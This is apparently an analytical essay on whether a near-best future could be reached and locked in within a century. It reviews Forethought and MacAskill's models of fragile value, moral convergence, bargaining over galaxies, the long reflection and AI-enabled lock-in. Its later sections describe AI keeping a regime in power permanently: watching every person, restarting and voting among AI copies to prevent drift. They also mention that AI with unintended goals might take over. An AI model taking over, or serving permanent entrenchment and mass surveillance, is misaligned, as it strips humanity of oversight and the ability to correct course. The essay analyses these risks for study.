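If every factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a single factor has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.5, the product of two has a 15% chance, and the product of three has about a 3% chance. These figures compare futures with perfection. The last two columns of the table make the correct comparison, which is with Moorhouse and MacAskill's best feasible future, the one at the 99.99th percentile. With many factors, even that future is far from perfect.

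| Number of factors | Chance that the product exceeds 0.5 | Product in a best feasible future | Chance of a mostly-great future | Chance of a near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.99 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.92 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 0.64 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 4 in a billion | 0.11 | 0.08% | 0.015% |

The correction is small with two or three factors but very large with ten. The chance of a near-best future also can't fall below 0.01%, because the top ten-thousandth of futures are near-best by definition. Still, near-best futures are already rare in the model with only two factors.

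That result depends on the even spread from 0 to 1, which Moorhouse and MacAskill chose as an illustration. If wealth and freedom instead kept every factor between 0.8 and 1, the product of five factors would average 0.59 and never fall below about 0.33, so most futures would be mostly-great. The model shows how value could be fragile, but it isn't evidence that value is fragile, because nobody knows the real number of factors or how widely they vary.

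The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully about population and space, and a cruel dictator may get all three wrong. If five factors always had equal scores, the chance of a mostly-great future would rise from 0.6% to 13%, and the average product of their scores from 0.03 to 0.17. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also argues that more correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving the average score on any factor. However, some factors might conflict, because giving people more freedom would leave some of them freer to mistreat the minds they create.

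The scores also can't go below zero, although some futures would be worse than extinction, such as one in which a civilisation filled galaxies with suffering. Allowing negative scores would fix this, but two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a future with two horrors would score as good. Any sensible fix has to subtract some harms instead of multiplying them. This objection doesn't make near-best futures any more common, but it means the model scores the worst futures too highly. MacAskill (2025) replies in *Better Futures* that the work focuses on making good futures better and isn't opposed to preventing terrible ones. He tentatively gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness.

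### Why most moral views might be demanding

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if value keeps growing in proportion to resources, as unbounded linear views hold, a mostly-great future has to use most of the accessible universe and use it extremely well. A civilisation that used 80% of the resources and got 60% of the best possible value from each unit would achieve only 48% of what was possible. As *The case for trying to make good futures better* points out, putting only half of space to its best use loses as much value as a 50% risk of extinction.

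How well a civilisation has to use its resources to be near-optimal depends on how much better the best use is than a merely good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is probably huge, so almost any use that wasn't carefully chosen would be far from the best. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. This is thin evidence about what the best possible minds could experience. But there are so many ways to use a galaxy that it would be surprising if most were nearly as good as the best.

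On linear views, a utopia around one star achieves about 10^−22 of the possible value, because the affectable universe contains about 10^22 stars. These views have the unwelcome consequence that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be worth about 90 million billion times as much as a guarantee of that utopia. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that extreme outcomes may be likely enough to leave the future with no well-defined expected value on views that add up value and are neutral about risk. Those views, taken alone, would then never rank any real-world option above another. MacAskill's estimate that surviving futures achieve on average under 10% of the best feasible value would also be meaningless on those views.

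The natural way to avoid this kind of fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit usually doesn't help, because its effect depends on what it applies to.

The flattening curve could apply to the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, as they think it probably does, humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small change, the curve is nearly straight. With a million other civilisations already in the total, half of humanity's possible contribution would add almost exactly half as much value as the full contribution. The view therefore works like a linear one and is just as fussy about what counts as near-optimal. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) develops this kind of argument for a range of views on which value isn't a simple sum. The argument depends on there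 being a great deal of life elsewhere, which nobody has observed.

Alternatively, the limit could apply only to the difference humanity makes. A modest civilisation might then get close to it, depending on how good and bad things combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to apply the limit to the goods and the bads separately and then subtract. Suppose a utopia around one star is worth half the maximum, and an equal quantity of bad things is equally bad. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars that devotes one part in 10^22 to bad things has one star's worth of them. Its goods score almost the maximum of 1, but its bads subtract at least 0.5, so it just misses being mostly-great. In a world with $400 trillion of wealth, the same share spent on something bad would be four millionths of a cent.

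The example is striking mainly because the civilisation is so big. Suppose a civilisation gains 1 − 2^(−g) points for *g* stars' worth of goods and loses 1 − 2^(−b) points for *b* stars' worth of bads. Ten stars with 1% bads score 0.93, which is near-best. A hundred stars with the same 1% score 0.5, and a thousand score almost zero. So this view is demanding only for large civilisations, which must remove nearly all of their bads to score well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread settlement of space is likely if humanity survives. They also think there may be no limit to how much value bads can subtract, which would make the view stricter.

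The remaining option is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit. This view is easygoing, but it has a strange result. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by many more galaxies of happiness, making the future no better than extinction, adding one small utopia around one star would make it mostly-great. On views that count only the difference humanity makes, one option can also rank above a second even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. And if bads have no lower limit, even a small risk of a terrible future can make extinction look better than survival.

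From this survey, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views occupy a narrow part of the range and aren't very plausible. The first claim is well supported, but the correct view could still lie in that narrow part. They object that easygoing views have bizarre implications, but preferring a tiny chance of a near-best future to a certain utopia is also bizarre. Someone who finds that preference harder to accept than the balanced galaxies example can reasonably keep an easygoing view.

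The answer also depends on how we combine the views when we are unsure which is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill divide their confidence equally among three sample views, one unbounded and two bounded. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view, so its plain average is 0.53, which counts as mostly-great. But averaging assumes that the difference in value between extinction and a best feasible future is the same on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, on this assumption, the unbounded view would have lost nearly all its influence in the 1920s, when astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than previously thought.

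They think it is more plausible to match the views wherever the views seem to agree, for instance on how bad suffering is. With their sample numbers, the unbounded view then dominates, and common-sense utopia scores about 0.0003. Whether that utopia counts as mostly-great or almost worthless therefore depends on how the views are matched, a technical question that philosophers haven't settled.

### The gamble

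Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by gambles, so a 60% chance of a near-best future with a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.54. Anyone who thinks common-sense utopia isn't mostly-great must therefore consider that gamble better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, a conclusion most people would find appalling.

Some of the horror may come from imagining the deaths of people alive now. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* removes that part by having extinction come only after a few hundred years. Its summary acknowledges that intuition still strongly favours the certain utopia over even a 10% chance of the best future, but concludes that the intuition is mistaken.

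Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish between hoping for a gamble and choosing it. Someone could think the gamble is better and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. This answers the worry that their view would justify reckless action, but not the objection of someone who wouldn't even hope for the gamble.

For such a person, the gamble is more a reason to give common-sense utopia a higher score than an objection to the definition. The scale doesn't measure caution separately, so even if two people agreed exactly on how much happiness each future contains, the more cautious one would score the modest future higher. (Some cautious people break the rules of expected utility, on which the scale depends, so it can't score futures for them.) The common-sense reaction is therefore evidence for an easygoing view. How strong that evidence is depends on whether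 we can trust intuitions formed among a few hundred acquaintances to judge futures that span billions of galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a psychological reason to distrust intuitions about which futures are near-best. People tend to think that one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then get used to it and want something else. An attainable utopia may look near-best for the same reason. But this habit of wanting more could also lead people to find fault with a future that really was near-best.

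### Whether there is a best at all

All of this assumes that there is a complete ranking of futures, which many value pluralists deny. They think freedom, knowledge, beauty and happiness are all valuable, but that no common measure settles every conflict between them. If one future has more art and another has more liberty, it may be that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either. If they're right, futures can't all be ranked from worst to best, so no future is at the 99.99th percentile.

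A pluralist could still call a future near-optimal if no feasible future is clearly better, so many quite different societies could qualify. A society with a plain defect would still fall short, however. If owning digital minds is wrong, a common-sense utopia where people own them is worse than the same society after freeing them, however the pluralist compares art with liberty. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that a complete ranking is a "very substantive assumption" that further work should examine. They also cite research showing that some incomplete rankings still allow numerical measurement.

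Another kind of pluralist objects to anyone trying to design an ideal society. MacAskill mostly agrees, and his optimum is a standard for measuring futures rather than a plan for one. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. A later Forethought essay adds that many utopias since Plato's *Republic* look quite dystopian to modern readers.

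Other critics reject maximising. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* criticises MacAskill's earlier work for relying on the utilitarian idea that we should respond to value by producing as much of it as possible. We could instead protect what is valuable, or decide that there is enough of it. MacAskill replies that his argument doesn't require anyone always to maximise the good, and that duties to people alive now also count. He adds that almost everyone needs some way to compare outcomes, if only to explain why a trillion tortured people would be worse than a billion slightly unhappy ones.

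That reply shows that futures can be better or worse, but not why someone who believes in "enough" should care what percentage of the best feasible value a future achieves. If a hundred billion people are free, safe and happy, and nobody is suffering or oppressed, such a person may see nothing seriously wrong with a score of 0.0001. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think many low-scoring futures would be wonderful in absolute terms.

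### What the standard does to the deadline

If freedom and plenty are enough, reaching a near-optimal state within a century depends mostly on technology and distribution. Even ordinary economic growth could produce enough by then for everyone to live like a wealthy American. Poor people would still need a share of that output, and society would have to keep its freedoms and avoid mistreating any minds it creates. Those are hard political problems, but people already know roughly what solving them would involve.

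On a demanding standard, society could manage all of that by 2060 and still be on course to achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible. It would also have to work out which minds matter, what makes their lives go well, how many there should be and who should own the stars. A faster technology explosion would bring these decisions forward, but we can't use trends in computing power or factory output to predict when anyone will find the answers. The chance of success then depends mainly on values, including whether enough people would aim for the best future or move towards it through bargaining. According to Forethought, thinking about that possibility led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1% of the value of the best feasible future to between 5% and 10%.

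## Whether people would agree on such a state in time

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains how near-best futures could be rare among possible futures and still have a reasonable chance of happening if people aim for them. It compares them to aircraft, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies. Most people with power might come to hold the right values and act on them, or a minority might hold those values and bargain with everyone else.

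Society could also reach a near-optimal state without aiming for it. Few people in history tried to make the whole world rich, yet people pursuing their own gain made it much richer. Forethought doubts that self-interest would lead to a near-best future in the same way. People who profit from owning digital minds have no selfish reason to free them, and people who don't exist yet can't pay anyone to create them.

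### If most people came to agree

Widespread agreement would be enough only if most people with power reached an accurate view of what makes the future good and cared enough to act on it. (Those who doubt that any moral view is objectively correct can read "accurate" as matching the values they would hold after ideal reflection.) Some readers of Forethought's drafts thought this so likely that even a world dictator would probably work out what was good and do it.

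There are some reasons to hope that people would agree in time. Much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and AI could help settle what the consequences would be. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have also improved over the last few centuries, at least by the standards of most people today.

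But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on wanting them now may want different things once everyone has plenty of both. Forethought compares people today to walkers who are still close together ten metres from a shared starting point, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

Social pressure also explains some of today's agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Past moral progress often depended on mistreated groups campaigning for themselves. Chickens can't campaign, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

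Wealth might make people more generous. Each extra house adds less to a billionaire's life, but each extra donation may do as much good as the first, so very rich people should eventually spend most of their money on others. Forethought checked this against the behaviour of today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return yields $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Excluding the income they reinvest would raise the share, but it is little evidence that wealth makes people altruistic.

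Forethought's main argument that widespread convergence is unlikely doesn't depend on this evidence. If there are objective moral truths, they may strike most people as alien, and people could learn them without caring about them or avoid learning them. If there aren't, nothing would make people who start from different views reach the same conclusions. To converge, even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

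The argument that people wouldn't converge is stronger if there are no objective moral truths, because people already disagree about which experiences matter. If there are such truths, the argument relies on the claim that the true morality would seem alien, which is a guess because nobody has identified that morality. Both versions also assume that only a narrow range of outcomes is near-optimal, but someone whose considered ideal is a common-sense utopia doesn't need everyone else to share it exactly.

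### A bargain over galaxies

Forethought is more hopeful about bargaining. A collector with a tiny fraction of the world's money can buy most of the surviving Roman coins of one type, because most of their owners would rather have the money. Groups with different moral views could make similar trades, since they often want different things from the same resources.

Suppose two groups are dividing all the galaxies within reach. The majority has 90% of the power and the minority has 10%, and without a deal each gets that share of everything, including the Milky Way. The majority mainly wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way. It gives 95 points to having the whole Milky Way and 5 points to having all the other galaxies, and partial shares score proportionally. The minority values all galaxies equally, so its score is the percentage of them that it controls.

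Without a deal, the majority scores 90 and the minority scores 10. Suppose the minority trades its tenth of the Milky Way for nearly all the majority's distant galaxies, leaving the majority with 1% of all distant galaxies. The majority gains 9.5 points from the Milky Way and loses 4.45 from the distant galaxies. Its score rises to 95.05, and the minority's rises to 99. If the minority is right about ethics and uses its galaxies well, the deal raises the value of the future from about 0.1 to nearly 1.

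How many distant galaxies a minority can get through trade depends on how much it starts with. The majority puts only a twentieth of its total value on those galaxies, so on the best terms it would accept, trade multiplies the minority's share of them by 20. A minority that begins with 2.5% of everything could therefore get 50% of the distant galaxies, but one that begins with 0.1% could get only 2%. Forethought considers minorities as small as one person in a million. For a group that small to get half the galaxies, the majority would have to put less than about two millionths of its total value on everything outside the Milky Way.

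Groups could also trade because some want resources sooner than others or are more willing to take risks. Sometimes they could share the same resources. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, a society of blissful, wise people might give both most of what they want. Sharing doesn't always work between groups whose values sound alike. Two religions that agree that worship matters most, but disagree about which god to worship, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

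The galaxy bargain depends on the majority not wanting distant galaxies very much, but great wealth could change that. People who have everything they want at home might start to want millions of copies of themselves, or galaxies as collector's items. If the majority came to value all galaxies equally, the minority would have nothing special to offer, so its share wouldn't grow.

Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the whole population. If 1% of the population were altruists of the right kind, they would then make up 10% of those competing for distant galaxies. To make up half, they would have to be 5% of the population and agree with one another.

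People can also cooperate to pay for things that each of them values only slightly. In an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill discussed such "moral public goods" with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Suppose each of 10,000 people values a dollar spent on ending poverty as much as a tenth of a cent spent on themselves. None of them would give a dollar alone, but if they all agree to give one, poverty relief gets $10,000, which each of them values as much as $10 spent on themselves. The deal doesn't require anybody to change their values, but it does require a way to stop people from benefiting without paying.

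### How the gain disappears

The table continues the galaxy example with a threat and with a contest for everything.

| What happens | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 90 | 10 |
| Trade | 95.05 | 99 |
| Trade, then a threat; the minority gives in | 99.55 | 9 |
| Trade, then a threat; the majority carries it out | 95 | −1 |
| Winner takes all, on average | 90 | 10 |

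After the trade, the majority still holds 1% of the distant galaxies. Suppose it threatens to fill them with suffering, and the minority considers a galaxy of suffering a hundred times as bad as a galaxy of its own projects is good. If the majority carried out the threat, it would lose 0.05 points and the minority would lose 100. To prevent this, the minority would hand back almost all of its distant galaxies. If it surrenders 90% of the distant galaxies, it keeps 9%, which is less than it had before any deal.

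The threat works well because the minority weighs bad things much more heavily than good ones. If it weighed them equally, it would lose only one point from the same threat and would have little reason to give in. Forethought also suspects that people with the right values would be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

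Future AI might be able to enforce contracts that nobody can break, which would let groups trade without trusting each other. But the same ability could make threats more believable. Laws already forbid many kinds of blackmail, but Forethought isn't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats, or that such a system would be stable.

In a winner-takes-all contest, the majority has a 90% chance of getting everything and the minority a 10% chance. Even if the fight destroys nothing, their average scores are only the same as with no deal, and lower than with trade. The minority most likely scores zero. Both sides therefore have a reason to rule out a contest in advance, but a winner has no reason to share afterwards. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought suggests that the United States and China could promise to share power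 before either knows which of them will lead in superintelligence. The chance to make such a promise could pass long before anyone reaches another galaxy.

Concentrated power also makes it less likely that anyone with the right values takes part in the bargaining. Suppose one person in a thousand holds those values and rulers are chosen at random. The chance that at least one ruler holds them is 0.1% with one ruler, 1% with ten, 63% with a thousand, and almost 100% with ten thousand. Real dictators aren't chosen at random, and MacAskill pointed out to Wiblin that Stalin, Hitler and Mao were much worse than randomly chosen people. He also said that people with total power are less likely to rethink their values.

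Majority voting can also block trades. A majority that found the minority's plans distasteful could ban all settlement of distant galaxies. After the trade, the majority would lose 0.05 points from this ban and the minority would lose nearly everything.

Forethought doesn't give a probability for either widespread convergence or partial agreement combined with trade. It considers the second "more realistic and promising", but expects serious obstacles. It thinks that if people could prevent destructive threats, trade would produce a mostly-great future except on views where value grows in proportion to resources. If no surviving future is worse than extinction, MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for the average value of surviving futures implies at most a 10–20% chance of a mostly-great one. The estimate doesn't specify how soon that future would be reached.

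### A very long discussion

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity take its time and proceed in three stages. Humanity would first reduce its risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there. It would then hold the long reflection before taking any bold, irreversible step, such as redesigning human biology. It would set out to achieve its potential only after that. Ord compares the first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity. Robin Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) quotes the proposal at length.

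Ord suggested that the reflection might last centuries or more. A research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), suggested "perhaps tens of thousands of years". The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed thousands or millions of years, and in 2018 MacAskill suggested a million. These estimates are clearly guesses, since they range from centuries to millions of years.

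MacAskill has since moved to the broader idea of viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future. The long reflection is one version of it. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework of many communities with different ideals, where people can freely leave any community and no community can impose its ideal on the others. MacAskill also compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, because viatopia would fix how decisions are made and leave the outcome open. He told 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

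Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This is a fairly modest requirement. A society with a 56% chance of a future 90% as valuable as the best feasible one, and a 44% chance of a future worth nothing, would qualify. So would a society certain to reach exactly half the best feasible value, although it could never become near-best.

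Hanson, an economist, objects that a long reflection would require something like a world government. He argues that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo, and that preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more control over people's lives than preventing nuclear war. People might also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, and it might last forever. Hanson draws on Stocker, who doubts in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that people who had spent 10,000 years on a shared philosophy project would ever want to stop.

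Ord anticipated part of this. He wanted only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody, which he distinguished from a world government. But those rules would prevent catastrophes, while Hanson is worried about ordinary change. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, an online discussion, replies that Hanson doesn't share the aim of making the future good by present human values, but even if that is true, it doesn't make the long reflection easier to organise.

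Postponing only a few decisions would be more practical. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in some areas for a limited time. For example, governments could temporarily ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, as Forethought suggests, while ordinary life went on changing. But deciding what to postpone already involves moral choices. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* notes that reducing the risk of catastrophe often means giving up some options, so humanity can't make itself safe first and leave all the moral questions for later.

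### Whether AI could shorten it

MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not need much calendar time, because superintelligence would do so much thinking. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting millions of years. AI might also be much better at philosophy than people. Nick Bostrom has compared our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are only just able to do philosophy.

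Adding more AIs helps less if each step of an argument depends on the one before. A million AIs can explore a million lines of argument at once, but finishing a chain of reasoning that would take a person a thousand years any sooner requires faster thinking. At 100 times human speed, the top of the range Amodei uses for powerful AI, a thousand-year chain takes ten years and a million-year chain takes 10,000. To finish the million-year chain within a decade, AI would have to think 100,000 times as fast as a person.

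AI could reach the right answer and still fail to persuade people. Forethought gives the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers the same way. Someone may even expect that a million years of reflection would convince them not to spend money on a partner's birthday present, but still not want to act on that conclusion now.

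People can change their minds quickly about some things. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But those conversations were about facts, and giving up a religion or accepting a stranger's idea of a good life usually takes longer. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online essay, argues that people lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. It argues that correcting these flaws will probably take a long time and might not succeed, and that building helpful AI probably wouldn't be enough.

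People could skip this process by letting AI decide for them. They would then have to choose which AI to trust, and AIs trained in different ways might give different answers. They would also have to accept conclusions they didn't understand. That might be acceptable for a tax code, but it is much harder to accept for a decision about which beings should exist.

Forethought imagines the events of the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, which shows how events can move too quickly for people to decide well. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide, and an AI could have listed his options well within that time. But in the real crisis, his advisers leaned towards an air strike at first and had to argue for several days before settling on a blockade. In the fast version, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov also has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching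 a nuclear torpedo.

Institutions would face the same problem. If technology advanced ten times faster, a president's four-year term would span as much technological change as forty years do now. In Forethought's sped-up version of the twentieth century, the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. AI could draft treaties and find compromises, but people would still have to read them, argue about them and vote. Forethought expects some negotiations to take years even with superintelligent help.

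Unlike Kennedy, who had to decide during a crisis, governments that trust one another can postpone settling the galaxies while people reflect. AI could therefore give people more time to think by making agreements easier to verify, as well as help them think faster.

### The hundred-year deadline

Suppose all the technical stages go quickly. Research-automating AI arrives in 2030, take-off lasts a year, and the next ten years bring a century of technological progress. If people start to reflect in 2041, they have 85 years until 2126, the end date used in the table, or 89 years if the 100-year window starts when the AI arrives. The table's last column shows how much of the reflection could still happen at human speed if AI did the rest instantly.

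| Length of reflection without AI | When it would end | Speed-up needed to finish by 2126 | Most that can stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 2341 | 3.5 times | 28% |
| 10,000 years | 12041 | about 120 times | 0.85% |
| 1 million years | 1002041 | about 12,000 times | 0.0085% |

If the reflection takes 300 years, the hundred-year claim is false even though every technical forecast in this example came true. People could have cures for most diseases and robots to do all their work by the 2060s, and still be discussing in 2341 what to do with the galaxies. Faster AI research wouldn't help much. Cutting take-off from a year to a day would save about a year. Even if the AI, take-off and the century of progress had come instantly in 2026, the reflection would end in 2326.

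Whether AI could shorten 300 years to 85 depends mostly on how much of that time people need to understand and consent. If they needed at most about a quarter of it and AI did the rest instantly, 85 years would be enough. It wouldn't be enough if most of the 300 years were needed for generations to grow up with new ideas and gradually accept them.

A society could become a viatopia much sooner, perhaps as soon as a well-run process of reflection began. That would put it on track, in MacAskill's sense, within the century. But people still deciding what to aim for could decide badly, so the society wouldn't yet be irreversibly on course.

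Bargaining might be faster because groups can agree on who gets what before they know how they will use it. In the galaxy example, the two groups could sign their deal in 2060 and spend the next 10,000 years working out what to do with their shares. But after a few centuries of reflection, the majority might discover that it cares about distant galaxies after all. It could then demand the galaxies back, unless the contract is unbreakable, in which case it has to live with its mistake.

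## Whether the state would last

A deal over the galaxies has to hold for as long as anyone uses them. A near-best future needs a good order, or a good succession of them, for most of the time that civilisation exists. How long a state lasts depends on the chance of leaving it each year. If that chance is a constant *p*, the chance of still being in the state after *n* years is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% yearly chance of leaving, the state has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. For even odds of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of leaving has to be about 7 in ten million.

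| Yearly chance of leaving | Still there after 100 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 7 in ten million | 99.99% | 99.3% | 50% |

A good first century would be very weak evidence that a society would last. A society with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse will probably survive a century but will almost certainly not last 10,000 years. People could know that they were irreversibly on course only if they understood what was keeping their society stable.

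The yearly chance of the state ending can also fall over time. Suppose a government has a 95% chance of staying in power for ten years, and uses those years to secure a 95% chance of staying for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years, and the government has a 42% chance of surviving them all. If its chance instead stayed at 95% for every ten years, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the periods doubled in length and the risk also halved each time, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, its chance of lasting forever would be about 90%. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls this kind of bootstrapping "lock-in escape velocity".

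### How AI could keep an institution going

Past regimes haven't come close to such low risks. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that this record is a poor guide, because AI could remove most of what has ended regimes so far: invasion, the deaths of leaders, disruptive inventions and rebellion. They claim that if AI could do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They make no claim about how likely people are to do this.

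Such an institution has to preserve its values exactly. Writing records only part of what people think, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. An AI could learn the founders' values in detail and apply them to new cases, and engineers could copy the AI without loss.

Error correction would keep the copies accurate. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping every year, which is far higher than the rate for real hardware. If the institution keeps three copies and once a year resets each bit to the value most copies show, the chance that a given bit ends the year wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With 11 copies, it is about 4 in ten billion. With 51 copies, a file of a million billion bits would almost certainly survive a million years without an error. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

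A perfectly preserved AI could still become disloyal, because it has to keep learning to run a country, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution restart the original AI whenever a hard case comes up. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then vote, and copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could keep them away from it or, in the extreme case, stop all philosophy and technological progress.

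The institution would also have to prevent rebellion, and it could afford to assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. But if computing gets six times cheaper every decade, the slow end of the historical range that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the cost would fall to about $3 trillion a year after thirty years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into unclaimed space.

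They assume that the institution has no outside rivals, either because it governs the world or because the major powers set it up together. MacAskill adds that two countries could let AI enforce a treaty between them if each could verify the other's military and police AIs.

Natural disasters would matter less than they do now. Ord estimates that humanity faces a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a natural existential catastrophe, or about one in a million per year. If that were the only risk, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation could do better, because the main global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight for years, and AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy.

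Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and outside threats "solid" but are less sure about loyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. That depends on people first learning to give AI the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If people fail to learn this, AI with unintended goals might take over, so ordinary, changeable politics wouldn't necessarily return.

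### How much this century could settle

MacAskill guesses that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. That could mean there is a one-in-three chance that the century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, or that the century is certain to settle some things and leave two thirds of the variance. The guess therefore doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of lock-in. In either case, the best possible forecast made in 2100 would have a correlation of about 0.58 with how the future turned out.

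He expects most of the reduction in variance to come from something other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He therefore attributes at least a sixth of today's variance to choices that surviving people make this century, such as those about who governs or who owns space.

His argument starts with the likely arrival of AGI. He cites Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, and in a summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years above one in three. He then expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead. Its leaders would want surveillance and control to get through a dangerous period, and medicine might let them live to enjoy their power indefinitely. He gives many historical examples of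 leaders who tried to entrench their ideas. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared by 1350.

Each step is plausible, but the essay doesn't calculate the one-third figure from them. It also doesn't show that rulers who want to keep power for ten years would want to lock anything in for a million years.

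Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a similar claim earlier when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to a civilisation that stays stable for billions of years. In *Weak Point in "Most Important Century": Lock-In* (2021), he called his treatment of that stability "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He had linked to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper makes a much more detailed case that lasting stability is possible, but mostly leaves open how likely it is.

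### Preserving a mistake

All these methods would preserve a terrible society just as well. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A future dictator might not need police, because he could have engineers design citizens who would never want to rebel.

Well-meaning people could make mistakes permanent too. Parents might choose their children's moral views, and believers might alter their own brains so that no evidence could shake their faith. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones have better views. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it could end that progress.

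Lock-in removes a society's chance to recover from a bad state. Suppose that each year a good society has a 1% chance of turning bad, and a bad one has a chance *b* of recovering. In the long run, the society is good for a share b / (0.01 + b) of the time. For that share to reach 90%, *b* has to be 9%, which means bad periods last about 11 years on average. Lock-in sets both chances to zero, so if people lock in an order that has a 30% chance of being good, there is a 70% chance that society will be permanently bad.

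A state that could improve but not decline would be better. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But voters can choose badly, and bad arguments can persuade people. If the institution overruled people whenever it considered them wrong, it would again be relying on its founders' judgement.

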